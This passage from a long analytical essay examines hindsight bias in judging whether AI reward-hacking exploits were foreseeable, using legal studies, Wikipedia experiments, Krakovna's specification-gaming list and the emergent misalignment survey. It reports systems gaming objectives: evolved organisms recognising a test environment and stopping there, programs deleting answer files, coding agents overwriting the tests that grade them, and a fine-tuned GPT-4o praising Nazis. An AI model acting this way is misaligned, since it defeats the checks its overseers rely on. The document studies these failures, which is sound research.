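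The probabilities changed much less than the verdicts. Participants' average estimate of the chance of a flood was about 9 percent in foresight and 13 percent in hindsight. A small rise could change many verdicts because the 10 percent threshold lay between these averages. Kamin and Rachlinski also consider that people may have reached a verdict first and then picked a probability above or below 10 percent to match it.

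Some of the rise could be sound reasoning. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts have failed to consider systematically whether an outcome is evidence about the earlier probability. In the flood experiment, many participants answered either 5 or 15 percent. Someone who found both figures equally believable would put the chance at 10 percent. A flood in the first winter is three times as likely if the true figure is 15 percent, so this person should now give 15 percent a weight of 3/4 and 5 percent a weight of 1/4, for a new estimate of 12.5 percent. That estimate is right for planning the next winter but not for judging the city at trial, because the city did not have the flood as evidence when it decided.

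The experiment has other limits. The participants were students who decided alone instead of deliberating as a real jury would, and nobody told them which side had the burden of proof. A trial also invites people to assign blame in a way that a committee hearing does not. The experiment shows that the groups disagreed about the same evidence, but not which of them estimated the risk better. The foresight group may have been wrong, since people may underestimate dangers that have never materialized.

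Hindsight bias affects potential jurors as well as students. Kamin and Rachlinski describe a 1989 experiment in which Casper, Benedict and Perry asked students and adults called for jury service to consider a suit against police officers for an illegal search. The legality of a search doesn't depend on what the police find, yet both groups were more sympathetic to the plaintiff when the police had found nothing than when they had found damning evidence.

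### Deciding whether an invention was obvious

A patent is valid only if the invention would not have been obvious, at the time, to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Whoever decides this already knows the invention and must judge whether it would have been obvious to a skilled person who had not seen it. This is the closest legal parallel to judging whether an AI exploit was predictable, because an exploit is also a solution to a problem. In CoastRunners, the problem was how to score many points and the solution was to circle in the lagoon, which everyone who now calls it obvious already knew before judging it.

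*Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) was the first paper to show experimentally that hindsight bias affects patent decisions. The bias distorted these decisions more than other legal judgments. Comparison with the flood experiment suggests that this is a large effect, since hindsight more than doubled the share of participants there who faulted the city's choice. Jury instructions that described the bias and warned against it did not reduce it.

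Mandel found that patent law's own safeguards against hindsight did not solve the problem either. One is indirect evidence, known as secondary considerations, such as proof that other skilled people had tried and failed to solve the same problem. Another is the Supreme Court's framework from *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), in which the court compares the invention with earlier work and determines the ordinary level of skill in the field. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, also required that something had suggested combining the known elements. Mandel concluded that decision-makers may often apply the obviousness rule too strictly and so reject patents on inventions that were not obvious.

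The bias is likely stronger for inventions than for floods because finding a solution takes a search, and someone who has been shown the answer no longer has to search. Jurors can still picture a winter without a flood, but it is much harder for them to imagine how many wrong approaches a person would have tried before finding the right one.

The simulated bicycle of 1998 and the reappearing targets were together enough to suggest that circling might score well in the boat race. Under the Federal Circuit's requirement, however, the behavior would count as predictable only if something had prompted the team to connect them. The paper on reward hacking by Amodei and colleagues was a general prompt to look for such problems, but it did not mention this game. Mandel's results suggest that people who already know the boat circled in the lagoon will find the connection too easily, even if they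 apply the test conscientiously.

Exploits can also be harder to foresee than inventions, because inventors usually work on a problem that somebody has stated. The people who chose CoastRunners as a benchmark would have had to think of asking how a boat could score well without racing before they could look for the answer. But they knew that a learning algorithm would try an enormous number of things and keep whatever scored, which is a reason to ask that question about every game.

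Mandel argues in *The Non-Obvious Problem* that the legal standard for obviousness is indeterminate. Courts have not settled how large a step an invention must take beyond earlier work, or how much skill the hypothetical ordinary person has, which makes the standard both too high and too low. People who say that a developer missed an obvious loophole usually leave the same questions open. A competent engineer who has spent ten minutes on a reward function may miss a loophole that is obvious to someone who has studied the function for a week.

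### What accident reviewers overlook

Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, argue that knowing the outcome makes reviewers oversimplify the situation people faced before an accident. They draw on hindsight bias and the related outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. In a 1991 study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, anesthesiologists tended to rate the same care as substandard when the patient had been harmed and acceptable when the outcome was neutral.

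According to Woods and Cook, reviewers make three mistaken assumptions. They assume people who know something will think of it whenever it matters. They assume that if information was physically available, people should have noticed its significance. And because they know which goal turned out to be critical, they assume it should have been the priority at the time, and overlook the goals that competed with it.

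The first of these assumptions fits the boat race well. Amodei was already an expert on reward hacking, but that doesn't mean the team must have been careless. Education researchers have long studied what they call inert knowledge, which people can show in one setting, such as an exam, and fail to use in another where it is relevant. Someone can write expertly about reward hacking in general and still not think of it while choosing games for a benchmark, which is a different activity.

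Woods and Cook also describe 1940s investigations of military plane crashes. The investigators blamed pilots because the planes could fly and the instruments showed the necessary information. In 1947, Fitts and Jones found that the layout of displays and controls led pilots to misread instruments or operate the wrong control fairly often. Pilots usually caught these errors, and disasters mostly happened when other things went wrong too. An investigator who looked only at crashes would have seen a few bad pilots and missed that the same mistakes were common on flights that landed safely. Assuming that a score measures what its designers intend may be a similar mistake. Developers probably do it all the time, and it usually has no consequences because the agent never finds a loophole.

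Woods and Cook write that researchers are often good at predicting what kind of errors people will make, but very weak at predicting when and how often they will make them. The 2016 warning about reward hacking likewise named the kind of failure but not the particular case.

The argument is persuasive, but it rests on case studies and on laboratory findings from other settings. Woods and Cook concede that few data exist on how people with a stake in a system react when it fails. The argument can also be taken too far. Some accidents are due to carelessness, but an investigator who always looks for reasons why a decision made sense at the time will find them, just as a prosecutor will always find a warning that somebody ignored.

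### Hindsight in Wikipedia articles

Most people learn about an accident or an exploit from a written account, which may itself be biased. Wikipedia is convenient for testing this because it keeps every earlier version of an article. *I knew it all along* (von der Beck, 2018) includes three studies that von der Beck carried out with Aileen Oeberst and other colleagues. The studies used this version history or imitated Wikipedia in the laboratory.

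They took 33 events, including elections, sports results, scientific discoveries and disasters, and found German Wikipedia articles that existed before each event. For the Fukushima nuclear disaster, for example, they used the article on the power plant. They compared the last version before the event, the first version that mentioned it, and the version eight weeks later. Ten coders who did not know the research question rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each version suggested that a particular event would happen.

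Of the six categories, only disasters showed a reliable change in ratings. Those articles became more suggestive, but only in the version from eight weeks later. The delay suggests that the bias appears when authors start to explain the outcome, not when they merely add it to the article. However, there were only six disasters, so one or two unusual articles could have had a large influence.

The bias came from the facts that Wikipedia authors chose to include. They rarely wrote sentences such as "it was not surprising that this happened." The later Fukushima article mentioned risks of the reactor type that were known before the disaster but missing from the earlier article. An article can follow Wikipedia's rules on reliable sources and neutral writing while including only the facts that point toward the outcome. A report on the boat race can do the same by describing the reappearing targets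 and leaving out everything else about the game.

An experiment then tested whether biased authors write biased articles. Von der Beck and colleagues invented a dam in the Pyrenees and gave 176 people eleven made-up newspaper clippings about it. One clipping described its state-of-the-art construction, and another reported protests over its safety. Some participants also learned that the dam had collapsed in 1993. In a pilot study with the same clippings, people who didn't know about the collapse gave it a 6.1 percent chance, while those who knew gave it 15.6 percent. That nearly triples the odds, a larger increase than Fischhoff's average of 1.96 times, and fits the pattern that the odds rise most for unlikely outcomes.

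In the main experiment, participants spent 35 to 40 minutes writing a Wikipedia-style article about the dam, alone or in groups of three. Raters who did not know which participants had heard about the collapse scored how likely each article made a disaster seem. Articles by participants who knew of the collapse averaged 2.49 out of 5, compared with 1.92 for the others. Writing in a group made no difference. The scores also tracked how likely and how inevitable the participants personally thought the collapse had been, which suggests that at least part of the bias came from them. But articles that mentioned the collapse also told the raters the outcome, which may have biased the raters too. A computer count of words associated with hindsight, such as "hence" and "always," showed no difference between the two sets of articles.

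Von der Beck also tested whether the bias passes to readers. One experiment used a 2009 accident at a Siberian hydroelectric power station that killed 75 people. Some participants learned only that the accident had happened and what caused it, while others read the Wikipedia article as it stood eight weeks later. In another experiment, 446 people from six countries read the Fukushima article from either before or after the disaster. Everyone was asked about the disaster, so the experiment compared two versions of the text. The table shows how the later article changed readers' impressions.

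| Event | Likelihood | Foreseeability | Inevitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siberian power station | Higher, but could be chance (p = 0.09) | No clear difference | Higher |
| Fukushima | Higher by 1.2 points on an 11-point scale | Higher by 0.27 on a 5-point scale | No difference |

Biased articles seem to increase readers' hindsight bias, although it is unclear which component they affect. In a smaller follow-up on Fukushima, the later article raised likelihood ratings among American readers but not among Vietnamese readers. The later articles also contained real information about risks, and readers may have been right to take some of it into account.

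In *What determines hindsight bias in written work?*, Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2022) examined 40 Wikipedia articles and ran three preregistered experiments in which a total of 720 people wrote or edited articles. They found hindsight bias in articles on various kinds of events. Its strength depended on how much the event made people want an explanation and how much verifiable information about causes was available. They found no evidence that content rules like Wikipedia's affected the bias. They suspect that disaster coverage, research reports and written expert opinions are especially prone to it.

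Reports of specification gaming often meet both conditions, because the behavior is strange enough to need an explanation and developers can usually find one in the reward function.

### Do experts do better?

Professionals show hindsight bias too. Kamin and Rachlinski cite studies that found it in surgeons appraising surgical cases and in physicians assessing a diagnosis. The anesthesiologists in the 1991 study were judging care in their own specialty, but they showed outcome bias, which accurate probability estimates would not necessarily have prevented.

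Expertise may reduce the bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people familiar with the task, and Reid Hastie and Kip Viscusi reported in 1998 that judges were less susceptible than jurors. One possible reason is that experts have seen similar situations turn out differently, so they more easily remember that this one could have too.

Experts might instead show more hindsight bias, because people show more of it when they can easily explain an outcome, and experts are good at explaining outcomes in their field. A reinforcement learning researcher may understand why the boat circled as soon as they hear that the targets reappear, while a layperson may need a longer explanation. On balance, the evidence suggests that experienced people show somewhat less bias, but it comes mainly from fields such as medicine and law. An AI developer's experience may also be out of date,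 since someone who has watched hundreds of game-playing agents may not have seen a language model exploit a program that grades its code.

### AI developers judging a loophole

The foresight group in the flood experiment considered a single danger that someone else had named, and they had no other work to do. Anyone checking the thousand environments in OpenAI's Universe would have had to decide which ones to examine and what to look for. An experiment in which developers read about one loophole and estimate its probability would therefore overstate how many of them would have found it on the job.

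Hand's formula shows how this can mislead a reviewer. Suppose that checking one environment takes a day, that an undetected loophole wastes ten days of work, and that 10 of 200 environments contain one. Checking them all would take 200 days and save 100, so a team that skips the checks has made the right decision. But a reviewer who looks at any of those ten environments sees that a day of checking would have saved ten days of work, so all ten cases look like negligence. If an undetected loophole instead wastes 100 days, perhaps because the system is already in use, the 200 days of checking would save 1,000, and the team should do it.

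Lawsuits involve blame, but only some AI gaming behaviors do. The bakery's owner wanted compensation, whereas a boat circling in a video game hurts nobody, and the researchers who discover such behavior often publish it themselves. Colleagues discussing it informally may be less biased than jurors. Blame becomes more likely when an exploit ruins an expensive training run or reaches customers, because people then have the same reasons as in a trial to look for someone who should have known.

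Developers also often suspect an exploit before they can confirm it. Von der Beck reports two studies on whether suspicion alone can distort memory, one prompted by the 2014 disappearance of Malaysia Airlines flight MH370. People remembered their earlier beliefs as closer to their current ones than they had been, even though nobody knew what had happened. An engineer who becomes convinced in May that a model is cheating may therefore wrongly remember suspecting it in March, whether or not the model turns out to be cheating.

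Developers can often estimate how likely an outcome was much better than courts can. Nobody can rerun the bridge's first winter, but a team can often train the same agent again from different random starting points. If 4 of 20 agents end up circling in the lagoon, the algorithm had about a 20 percent chance of finding the exploit, however inevitable it seems afterwards. The team would still have to find out separately whether a person could have predicted that figure without training any agents.

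## The published record of gaming behaviors and how readers judge it

A team that trains the same agent twenty times can report how often an exploit appeared, but most exploits reach readers as a short account of one striking result. These accounts are like medical case reports, which describe a single patient and can establish that a drug may cause a rash, but not how many people get one. The published lists of specification gaming are collections of such accounts, so they can show that an exploit may occur but not how often.

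### How Krakovna compiled the list

Victoria Krakovna, who also led the 2020 DeepMind article on specification gaming, compiled the best-known collection of examples. She announced it in April 2018 in a blog and forum post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*. Krakovna merged existing lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others into one spreadsheet and added a form that let anyone submit more examples. The list started with 30. Krakovna later reported that the form had brought in another 20 and that the whole project had taken about ten hours. By April 2020, according to Krakovna and colleagues, the list had around 60 examples. People still use it, and forum posts were linking to it as recently as July 2026.

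Krakovna checks submissions against the definition because not every surprising solution is gaming. The post limits the list to behaviors that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions." Krakovna also puts the summaries into a common format and shortens or clarifies some of them.

A copy of the spreadsheet *Specification Gaming Examples* saved in April 2024 has 62 entries. Each has a title, a description and an original source, and many also credit whoever passed the example on or link to a video. The sources include journal articles, a YouTube video, a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner and a comment on a technology forum. The descriptions are typically one or two sentences long, and the one for the boat race has sixteen words.

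There is no column for what anybody expected, for other loopholes in the same environment, or for training runs in which the system did the task properly. Some descriptions include what the designers wanted the system to do, but the designers may or may not have thought it likely. A few descriptions contain some of the missing information. One, about agents playing hide-and-seek in a physics simulator, includes the detail that "in rare cases" an agent learned to grab a box and run away with it endlessly.

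The number of entries also doesn't show how often gaming happens. The hide-and-seek agents found four exploits, which share one entry, while three exploits from a single 1994 project on virtual creatures have an entry each. Of the 62 entries, 25 cite a source from 2018 or 2019, and only one cites a later source, from 2021. Researchers have found plenty of gaming in language models since 2020, so the dates more likely reflect when people were putting effort into collecting examples.

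### What the researchers expected

Fourteen of the entries come from a collection that does describe expectations, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). It covers digital evolution, in which a program generates many candidate designs, keeps the better ones, and makes the next generation from altered copies of them. In engineering work, a formula called the fitness function usually determines which designs are better, and it can have loopholes, like a reward.

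The organizers asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and kept 32. Their contributors became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from one's expectations, whether those came from intuition, experience or theory.

In 1997 Robert Feldt used digital evolution to write software for stopping planes that land on an aircraft carrier. The plane hooks a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt thought the problem was hard and expected evolution to need many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the physics simulator. The controllers were creating a force too large for the computer to store, so the value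 rolled over to zero. The simulator then sometimes registered no force and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have destroyed the plane and killed the pilot.

Feldt (1998) describes research on this system with a different purpose, to produce many versions of a program that would not all fail in the same way. The study tested 80 evolved programs on 10,000 test cases. The story of Feldt's surprise comes from the 2018 collection, about twenty years after the event. It is more believable than a bare claim of surprise because it includes what Feldt did, and someone who had expected the simulator to overflow would have looked there first.

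Charles Ofria's case has stronger evidence of this kind. Ofria was studying digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop mutations from making them copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The organisms had evolved to recognize the test environment by its unchanging inputs and to stop copying there.

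Ofria responded by giving the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. This helped, but rates still rose, because organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent. The failed repair is better evidence that the behavior was hard to predict than any memory of being surprised, because Ofria had just discovered one exploit in this system and was trying to prevent more, but still did not foresee the next.

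Peter Krcah had a similar experience with simulated creatures that were supposed to jump. The first fitness function measured the highest point that a creature's center of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimeters tall that jumped about 7 centimeters, but an occasional run produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah switched to measuring how high the block that started nearest the ground had risen. Some creatures then improved their jumps almost tenfold. When Krcah watched them, he saw long poles with a heavy head. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot into the air.

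The second exploit had a precedent in 1994, when Karl Sims rewarded virtual creatures for speed and they grew tall and fell over, some with a somersault. Krcah was building on Sims's research, which makes the exploit look easier to foresee, although Sims's creatures used the fall to move forward and Krcah's used it to lift a foot.

The spreadsheet's entry for Krcah's creatures includes the second fitness function and the pole, but not the fact that only some of the creatures behaved this way. It also omits the tower and the failed attempt to prevent it. According to the longer version, the designer chose the second function because the first had a loophole. Anyone who reads only the entry would think the choice was careless.

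The record of the fourth case includes a statement made at the time. A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary algorithm to play Q\*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops between platforms. The algorithm found two exploits. In one, which was already known, the player lures an enemy into jumping off the edge with it and collects points for the kill without losing a life. In the other, the player finishes the first level in a particular way and the game does not advance. Instead, the platforms blink and the score climbs to almost a million, compared with a previous record of about 24,000. In its 2018 report, quoted in the spreadsheet, the team wrote that the game did not advance for "a reason unknown to us."

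A forecaster who had studied the game's known bugs could have predicted the first exploit, but probably no one could have predicted the second. Lehman and colleagues add that even the game's original developers had not known of the bug after decades of play, although they had worked on a different version.

In these four cases, competent people failed to foresee particular exploits. We can't infer from them how often this happens, because the organizers were looking for surprises and chose the best of them, so exploits that everyone in the laboratory expected were unlikely to be included. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers in the field about how often they are surprised, perhaps with physiological measurements to check their answers.

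They also anticipated hindsight bias. They write that many of the results are easy to understand afterwards, so readers may discount how surprising they were. They ask readers to give the experimenters some leeway and consider them well placed to report their own surprise. The Nixon study is a reason to be careful about remembered expectations, but the usual error there was to recall having expected what happened, which would lead experimenters to understate their surprise. Wanting to tell a good story would lead them to exaggerate it, and nobody can say which influence was stronger in these cases.

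### Readers who find the examples obvious

Krakovna's post later came up in a community review of the forum's best posts of 2018. One reader greatly enjoyed the examples but declined to rate the post as important, because it all seemed obvious and the reader found it hard to see why anyone needed convincing. Feldt, Ofria and Krcah presumably did not find the behaviors obvious beforehand.

A single comment can't prove that the reader was showing hindsight bias. People who read that forum in 2018 had often been following arguments about badly specified goals for years, and this reader may well have expected AI systems to behave like this. The comment is also about the examples as a group. It is much easier to expect that some systems will game their objectives than to expect that organisms will play dead in a test environment, and the reader did not clearly claim to have expected anything that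 specific.

Krakovna had encountered a related reaction in conversation, where people who hear one example tend to say that the designers could simply have closed that loophole. Krakovna replies that any one loophole can seem obvious in hindsight, but fifty of them are much less obvious.

Developers can keep missing exploits even if each one was fairly easy to foresee. Suppose a designer has a 90 percent chance of spotting any given loophole. The chance of spotting all of fifty independent loopholes is 0.9 to the fiftieth power, or about half a percent. So a reader who finds every example obvious and a developer who keeps missing loopholes may both be describing their experience accurately, because the developer has to find every loophole, while the reader considers them one at a time after they have been pointed out.

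### How a description makes an exploit look foreseeable

Another of the 14 entries reduces an experiment to one sentence. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune were studying why neural networks forget old skills when they learn new ones. They evolved networks that had to learn which objects were safe to eat. Each network encountered several objects repeatedly and received a reward or punishment for eating them. To the researchers' surprise, some of the best networks had almost no internal connections and ignored most of what their sensors detected. Food and poison had always alternated, so the networks only had to do the opposite of what had worked last time.

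The spreadsheet's description is accurate, but it covers only the task, the alternating order, and the fact that the networks learned nothing about the objects. Most people who read it will feel that they would have shuffled the objects. The researchers also had to decide how many times to show each object, how strong the rewards should be, and how the connections in a network could change during its lifetime. The hard part was finding out that the order was the decision that mattered. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about simulators, where the false assumptions behind an exploit are often details that "simply never occurred to the designer."

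Readers of a description also don't see the exploits that might have occurred instead. Experiments with GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, show how many there can be. Its fitness function counts the tests a repaired program passes. When researchers asked it to fix a sorting program and tested only whether the output was in order, it made the program return an empty list. In another experiment, the tests compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, and it and all its competitors then received perfect scores. In a third, the researchers capped the processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

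Anyone asked in advance how GenProg would cheat would have had to consider these possibilities and many others that never happened. Suppose a system has a 50 percent chance of exploiting one of five equally likely loopholes. Each loophole then has a 10 percent chance. A reader who hears about only one of them may think it was the only loophole and give it the full 50 percent. Fischhoff's students had some protection from this mistake because the questionnaire always listed all four endings of the story.

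The third effect comes from explaining why an exploit worked. In the tweet about the robot vacuum cleaner, the owner had rewarded it for speed and penalized it for setting off its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, "because there are no bumpers on the back." The reader learns the reason along with the exploit and has no time to be puzzled. The entry for the million-point bug in Q\*bert includes no reason. If Pezzo is right that people who find a good explanation stop being surprised, readers should claim much more foresight about the vacuum cleaner than about Q\*bert. They would also have better grounds for that claim, since anybody can see where a vacuum cleaner's bumpers are. A fair test would therefore need to compare the same exploit with and without its explanation.

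### How large the effect could be

Fischhoff's experiment with a story about the war in Nepal gives some idea of how far knowing the outcome could shift a reader's judgment. The foresight group's probabilities for the four endings add up to 99.7 percent, close to the 100 that the instructions required. Each of the four hindsight groups was told that a different ending had happened, and the probabilities they gave those endings add up to 170.6 percent.

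Only one of the four outcomes could happen, so the probabilities the groups assigned should have added up to no more than 100 percent, but the total was about 71 points higher. No single group could have noticed this, because each gave a believable figure for one outcome and the excess appears only when all four figures are added. A reader of a published exploit is in the same position as one of these groups, because the reader sees one account of how an agent cheated, without three others in which the same agent cheated in different ways.

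The calculation below is an illustration and not a measurement of anybody's judgments about AI. Suppose an agent is certain to use exactly one of n loopholes, and each is equally likely. On average, Fischhoff's students multiplied the odds of a reported outcome by 1.96. A probability p therefore becomes

1.96p / (1 − p + 1.96p).

| Number of possible exploits | Chance of each beforehand | Chance after reading that it happened | Total over readers told of different exploits |
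|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 158% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 179% |
| 20 | 5% | 9% | 187% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 194% |

So an exploit whose chance was really 10 percent would seem, afterwards, to have had a chance of about 18 percent. As the number of possible exploits grows, the total approaches 196 percent but never reaches it. The total for the war in Nepal was larger than the one in the first row of the table because the students multiplied the odds of the war's possible endings by more than the average factor.

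A reader who gives an exploit a probability of 18 percent still doesn't find it obvious. A reader would have to multiply the odds by 81 to raise a probability from 10 to 90 percent. Even the largest multiplier Fischhoff found, 3.5, would raise it only to 28 percent. Hindsight bias of the size he measured is therefore too weak to explain why someone finds a particular unlikely exploit obvious. Such a reader may be thinking of gaming in general, or may have known something relevant about the system. Hindsight bias may also be stronger for exploits than for wars, because the description of an exploit leaves out the alternatives.

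Researchers could measure this directly by adapting Fischhoff's first experiment. They would describe Ofria's test environment to a foresight group and several hindsight groups, and tell each hindsight group about a different exploit, true or invented. If the probabilities the hindsight groups gave for their own exploits added up to far more than the foresight group's probabilities for the same exploits, at least some of the hindsight groups' sense that they would have predicted the exploit would have to be mistaken.

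### How a theory gains support it has not earned

People use theories to explain exploits as well as to predict them, so hindsight can make a theory seem more predictive than it was, just as it can make readers overestimate what they would have predicted. Fischhoff observed that when we try to understand a past event, we also test the rules we use to interpret the world. If we underestimate how surprising the event was, we subject those rules to "inordinately weak tests" and find little reason to change them.

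Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, draws on Krakovna's list in a way that shows where the danger lies. Manheim cites several entries, including the empty list and the deleted files, as examples of what can go wrong when a single agent optimizes an imperfect goal. The paper then sets out four ways in which a measure and a goal can come apart:

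- The measure is a noisy stand-in for the goal, and the gap between them grows as the system is optimized.
- The designers' model leaves out factors that become dominant after optimization.
- Optimization pushes the system into conditions where different rules apply.
- The designers have misunderstood what causes what.

Feldt's landing software fits the second description, since the designers' model left out the limit on how large a number the computer could store. It also fits the third, because arithmetic works differently above that limit. Manheim calls the set complete, and completeness is useful for sorting and discussing failures. But a scheme that can classify every exploit gains no support from any particular one. It would also have covered Feldt's controllers if they had cheated in some other way. Manheim aimed to illustrate failures that occur between several agents, and the single-agent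 cases serve only as background. Readers would be mistaken to count them as successful predictions.

Such mistakes could add up quickly. Imagine two theories that each gave an exploit a 10 percent chance. When the exploit occurs, it favors neither theory. But suppose a reader explains it using the first theory and comes to feel that this theory had made it 18 percent likely, while still remembering that the second gave it only 10. The exploit now appears to favor the first theory by a factor of 1.8. If the same thing happened with ten independent exploits, the first theory would appear to be ahead by more than 300 to 1, even though its forecasts were no better than the second's. This error depends on treating the theories differently, since a reader who inflated both probabilities by the same amount would still see a tie.

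Even so, the list is strong evidence that learning systems sometimes satisfy an objective as written while failing at the intended task. One well-documented case is enough to show this, and the list has dozens from very different kinds of system. It is poor evidence for claims about frequency, such as the 2016 forecast by Amodei and colleagues that reward hacking would become more common. Testing that forecast would require the number of systems in which researchers looked for gaming and did not find it, which the list doesn't contain.

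### Loopholes that designers did foresee

The published record of gaming behaviors probably makes people look less foresighted than they are, though it may seem to support the view that exploits are unforeseeable. Some people wrote down what they expected, and others prevented exploits that would otherwise have been in the record.

In their June 2016 paper, Amodei and colleagues listed six sources of reward hacking and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might close its eyes, or cover the mess with something it can't see through. If its reward depended on how much bleach it used, it might pour bleach down the drain. They also discussed learned reward functions, which might give absurdly high values to unusual inputs, and bugs in the software that calculates the reward. Several later entries in Krakovna's list resemble these specific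 warnings.

| Warning in June 2016 | Later case |
|---|---|
| A robot may exploit an imperfect view of its task, for example by covering up a mess | In 2017 a simulated hand hovered between the camera and an object, so that a human evaluator thought it was grasping the object |
| A learned reward function may be wrong about unusual behavior | In 2018 agents exploited faults in learned rewards in three Atari games; in 2019 a robot arm moved in a peculiar way that a learned classifier scored as certain success |
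| An agent may find an overflow bug in its reward function | In 2021 an algorithm controlling a simulated cheetah exploited the reward for forward speed and caused an overflow error |

The second row is the most impressive because learned reward functions are a fairly narrow subject and the paper gave a specific reason for expecting trouble with them. The first row is also a close match, although the paper's example was a robot that fooled its own sensors, while the hand fooled a person. Paul Christiano co-wrote the 2016 paper and led the 2017 study, so at least one of the people who ran into this exploit had helped describe the problem in advance.

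The warning in the third row deserves less credit. It concerned a buffer overflow, in which a program writes data outside the memory set aside for it, and the cheetah's overflow may have been of another kind. Feldt's controllers had also exploited an overflow almost twenty years earlier. Learning from old cases is a good way to make forecasts, but a forecast made that way is evidence that people can learn from the record, and weaker evidence that they could have made the forecast without it.

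Anyone who compiles a table like this already knows what happened and can choose the warnings that fit. The 2016 paper also warned that an agent might tamper with the sensor that counts its score. Some time after the list appeared, Krakovna wrote that there was still no real example of an agent taking control of its reward channel. Coding systems have since overwritten the tests that grade them, which seems to confirm the warning, though one could argue that GenProg had provided an example before the warning was made, since it had deleted the files with the correct answers by 2013. Whether and when a warning came true depends on how broadly one reads it, and someone who knows the outcome will be inclined to choose the reading that fits.

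The paper also gave no probabilities for its warnings. One of the six sources of reward hacking it listed was that complicated systems have more bugs, and therefore more ways to hack the reward. Almost any exploit of a simulator would count as confirming that warning.

Amodei and colleagues used the variety of examples to argue that it is more useful to look for general causes that make good objectives hard to write than to blame a bad objective on the incompetence of the person who chose it. If they are right, an expert can be confident that a project contains loopholes without knowing where they are.

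The argument from prevention is harder to document, because a loophole that someone closes before training produces no strange behavior and no anecdote. Some descriptions of experimental setups do record such foresight. In the mushroom study, the researchers randomly changed which objects were poisonous each generation, because evolution could otherwise have built the answers into the networks, leaving them nothing to learn. So the researchers had foreseen and closed this loophole, even though they overlooked the one created by the alternating order. The spreadsheet's entry mentions only the alternating order.

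Suppose a set of training environments contains 100 loopholes. The designers notice and close 60, and the agents find 10 of the remaining 40, which are published. All 10 published cases are failures of foresight, although the designers foresaw most of the loopholes. Now suppose the designers notice none, and the agents find the same 10. The published record is the same, so readers cannot tell from it whether designers foresee most loopholes or none.

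However, not every precaution counts as a correct prediction, because an agent might never have exploited the loophole even if it had been left open. Precautions can also create new loopholes. The researchers who capped GenProg's processor time were guarding against runaway programs, but the cap made it advantageous for programs to sleep forever. To find out whether closing a loophole was necessary, a team would have to leave it open in a copy of the environment and train an agent there.

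Other omissions make people seem better at predicting exploits than they are. Amodei and colleagues point out that reward hacking inside a larger system can often go undetected, and undetected exploits can't appear on any list. They are probably subtler on average than the ones researchers noticed. Readers who use examples like a boat going in circles or a robot driving backwards to judge how easy exploits are to foresee may be relying on an unusually easy sample.

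Lehman and colleagues write that more experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, although even these researchers sometimes get comical results when they first try a new simulation or experiment. The claim is plausible, and people who have spent decades in the field are worth listening to. But they formed this impression after seeing the results, and they had not written down their forecasts and scored them.

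## Surveys that asked for predictions before the results were known

Researchers have occasionally recorded what people expected of an AI system before telling them what it did. Lists of exploits don't include such predictions. The four studies described here had no hindsight group, so they can show whether people were surprised, but not how large their hindsight bias would have been.

### The survey on emergent misalignment

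In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others published a strange result about GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models. They had trained it further on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humans, and when asked whom to invite to a dinner party, the model listed leading Nazis. The team called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general.

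Betley, Tan and colleagues had not predicted the result either. Their conference slides, *Emergent Misalignment*, call it "a coincidental discovery." They had trained the model for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own learned behavior. When they asked the model whether it was aligned with human values, its answers suggested that it was not, so they looked further.

Emergent misalignment is unexpected generalization, not specification gaming. The examples taught the model to write insecure code, and training did not reward it for praising Nazis, so it was not exploiting a loophole. The two can occur together, however. Evans describes later research at Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks, which is gaming, and then began to misbehave in unrelated ways, which is generalization. People who fail to foresee the unrelated misbehavior might still foresee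 the cheating.

Before publishing, the team asked researchers who did not know the results to judge how surprising each item would be on a long list that mixed the real experimental results with other plausible ones. According to Evans's announcement, quoted in the blog post *on emergent misalignment*, these researchers found the real results highly surprising overall, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

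Hiding the real results in a list keeps the question from revealing which results occurred. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5 percent chance that training on insecure code would make a model praise Hitler. If a team asks about that result alone, and teams are ten times as likely to ask when they have seen the result as when they haven't, the researcher should raise the estimate to about 34 percent. Seeing the same result in a long list is much weaker evidence that it happened. The other items also help show whether a respondent calls everything surprising.

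Judging possible results from a list is easier than real forecasting because respondents don't have to think of the results themselves. Researchers who find a result surprising even when they read it in a list would probably not have thought of it unprompted.

Evans's description leaves out how many researchers took part, how the team chose them and how they rated the other items. The researchers rated surprise instead of giving probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Qureshi 2026), Evans called the survey "a little survey." He knew of no theory or argument that had predicted the result, though his team has since tried to forecast such effects.

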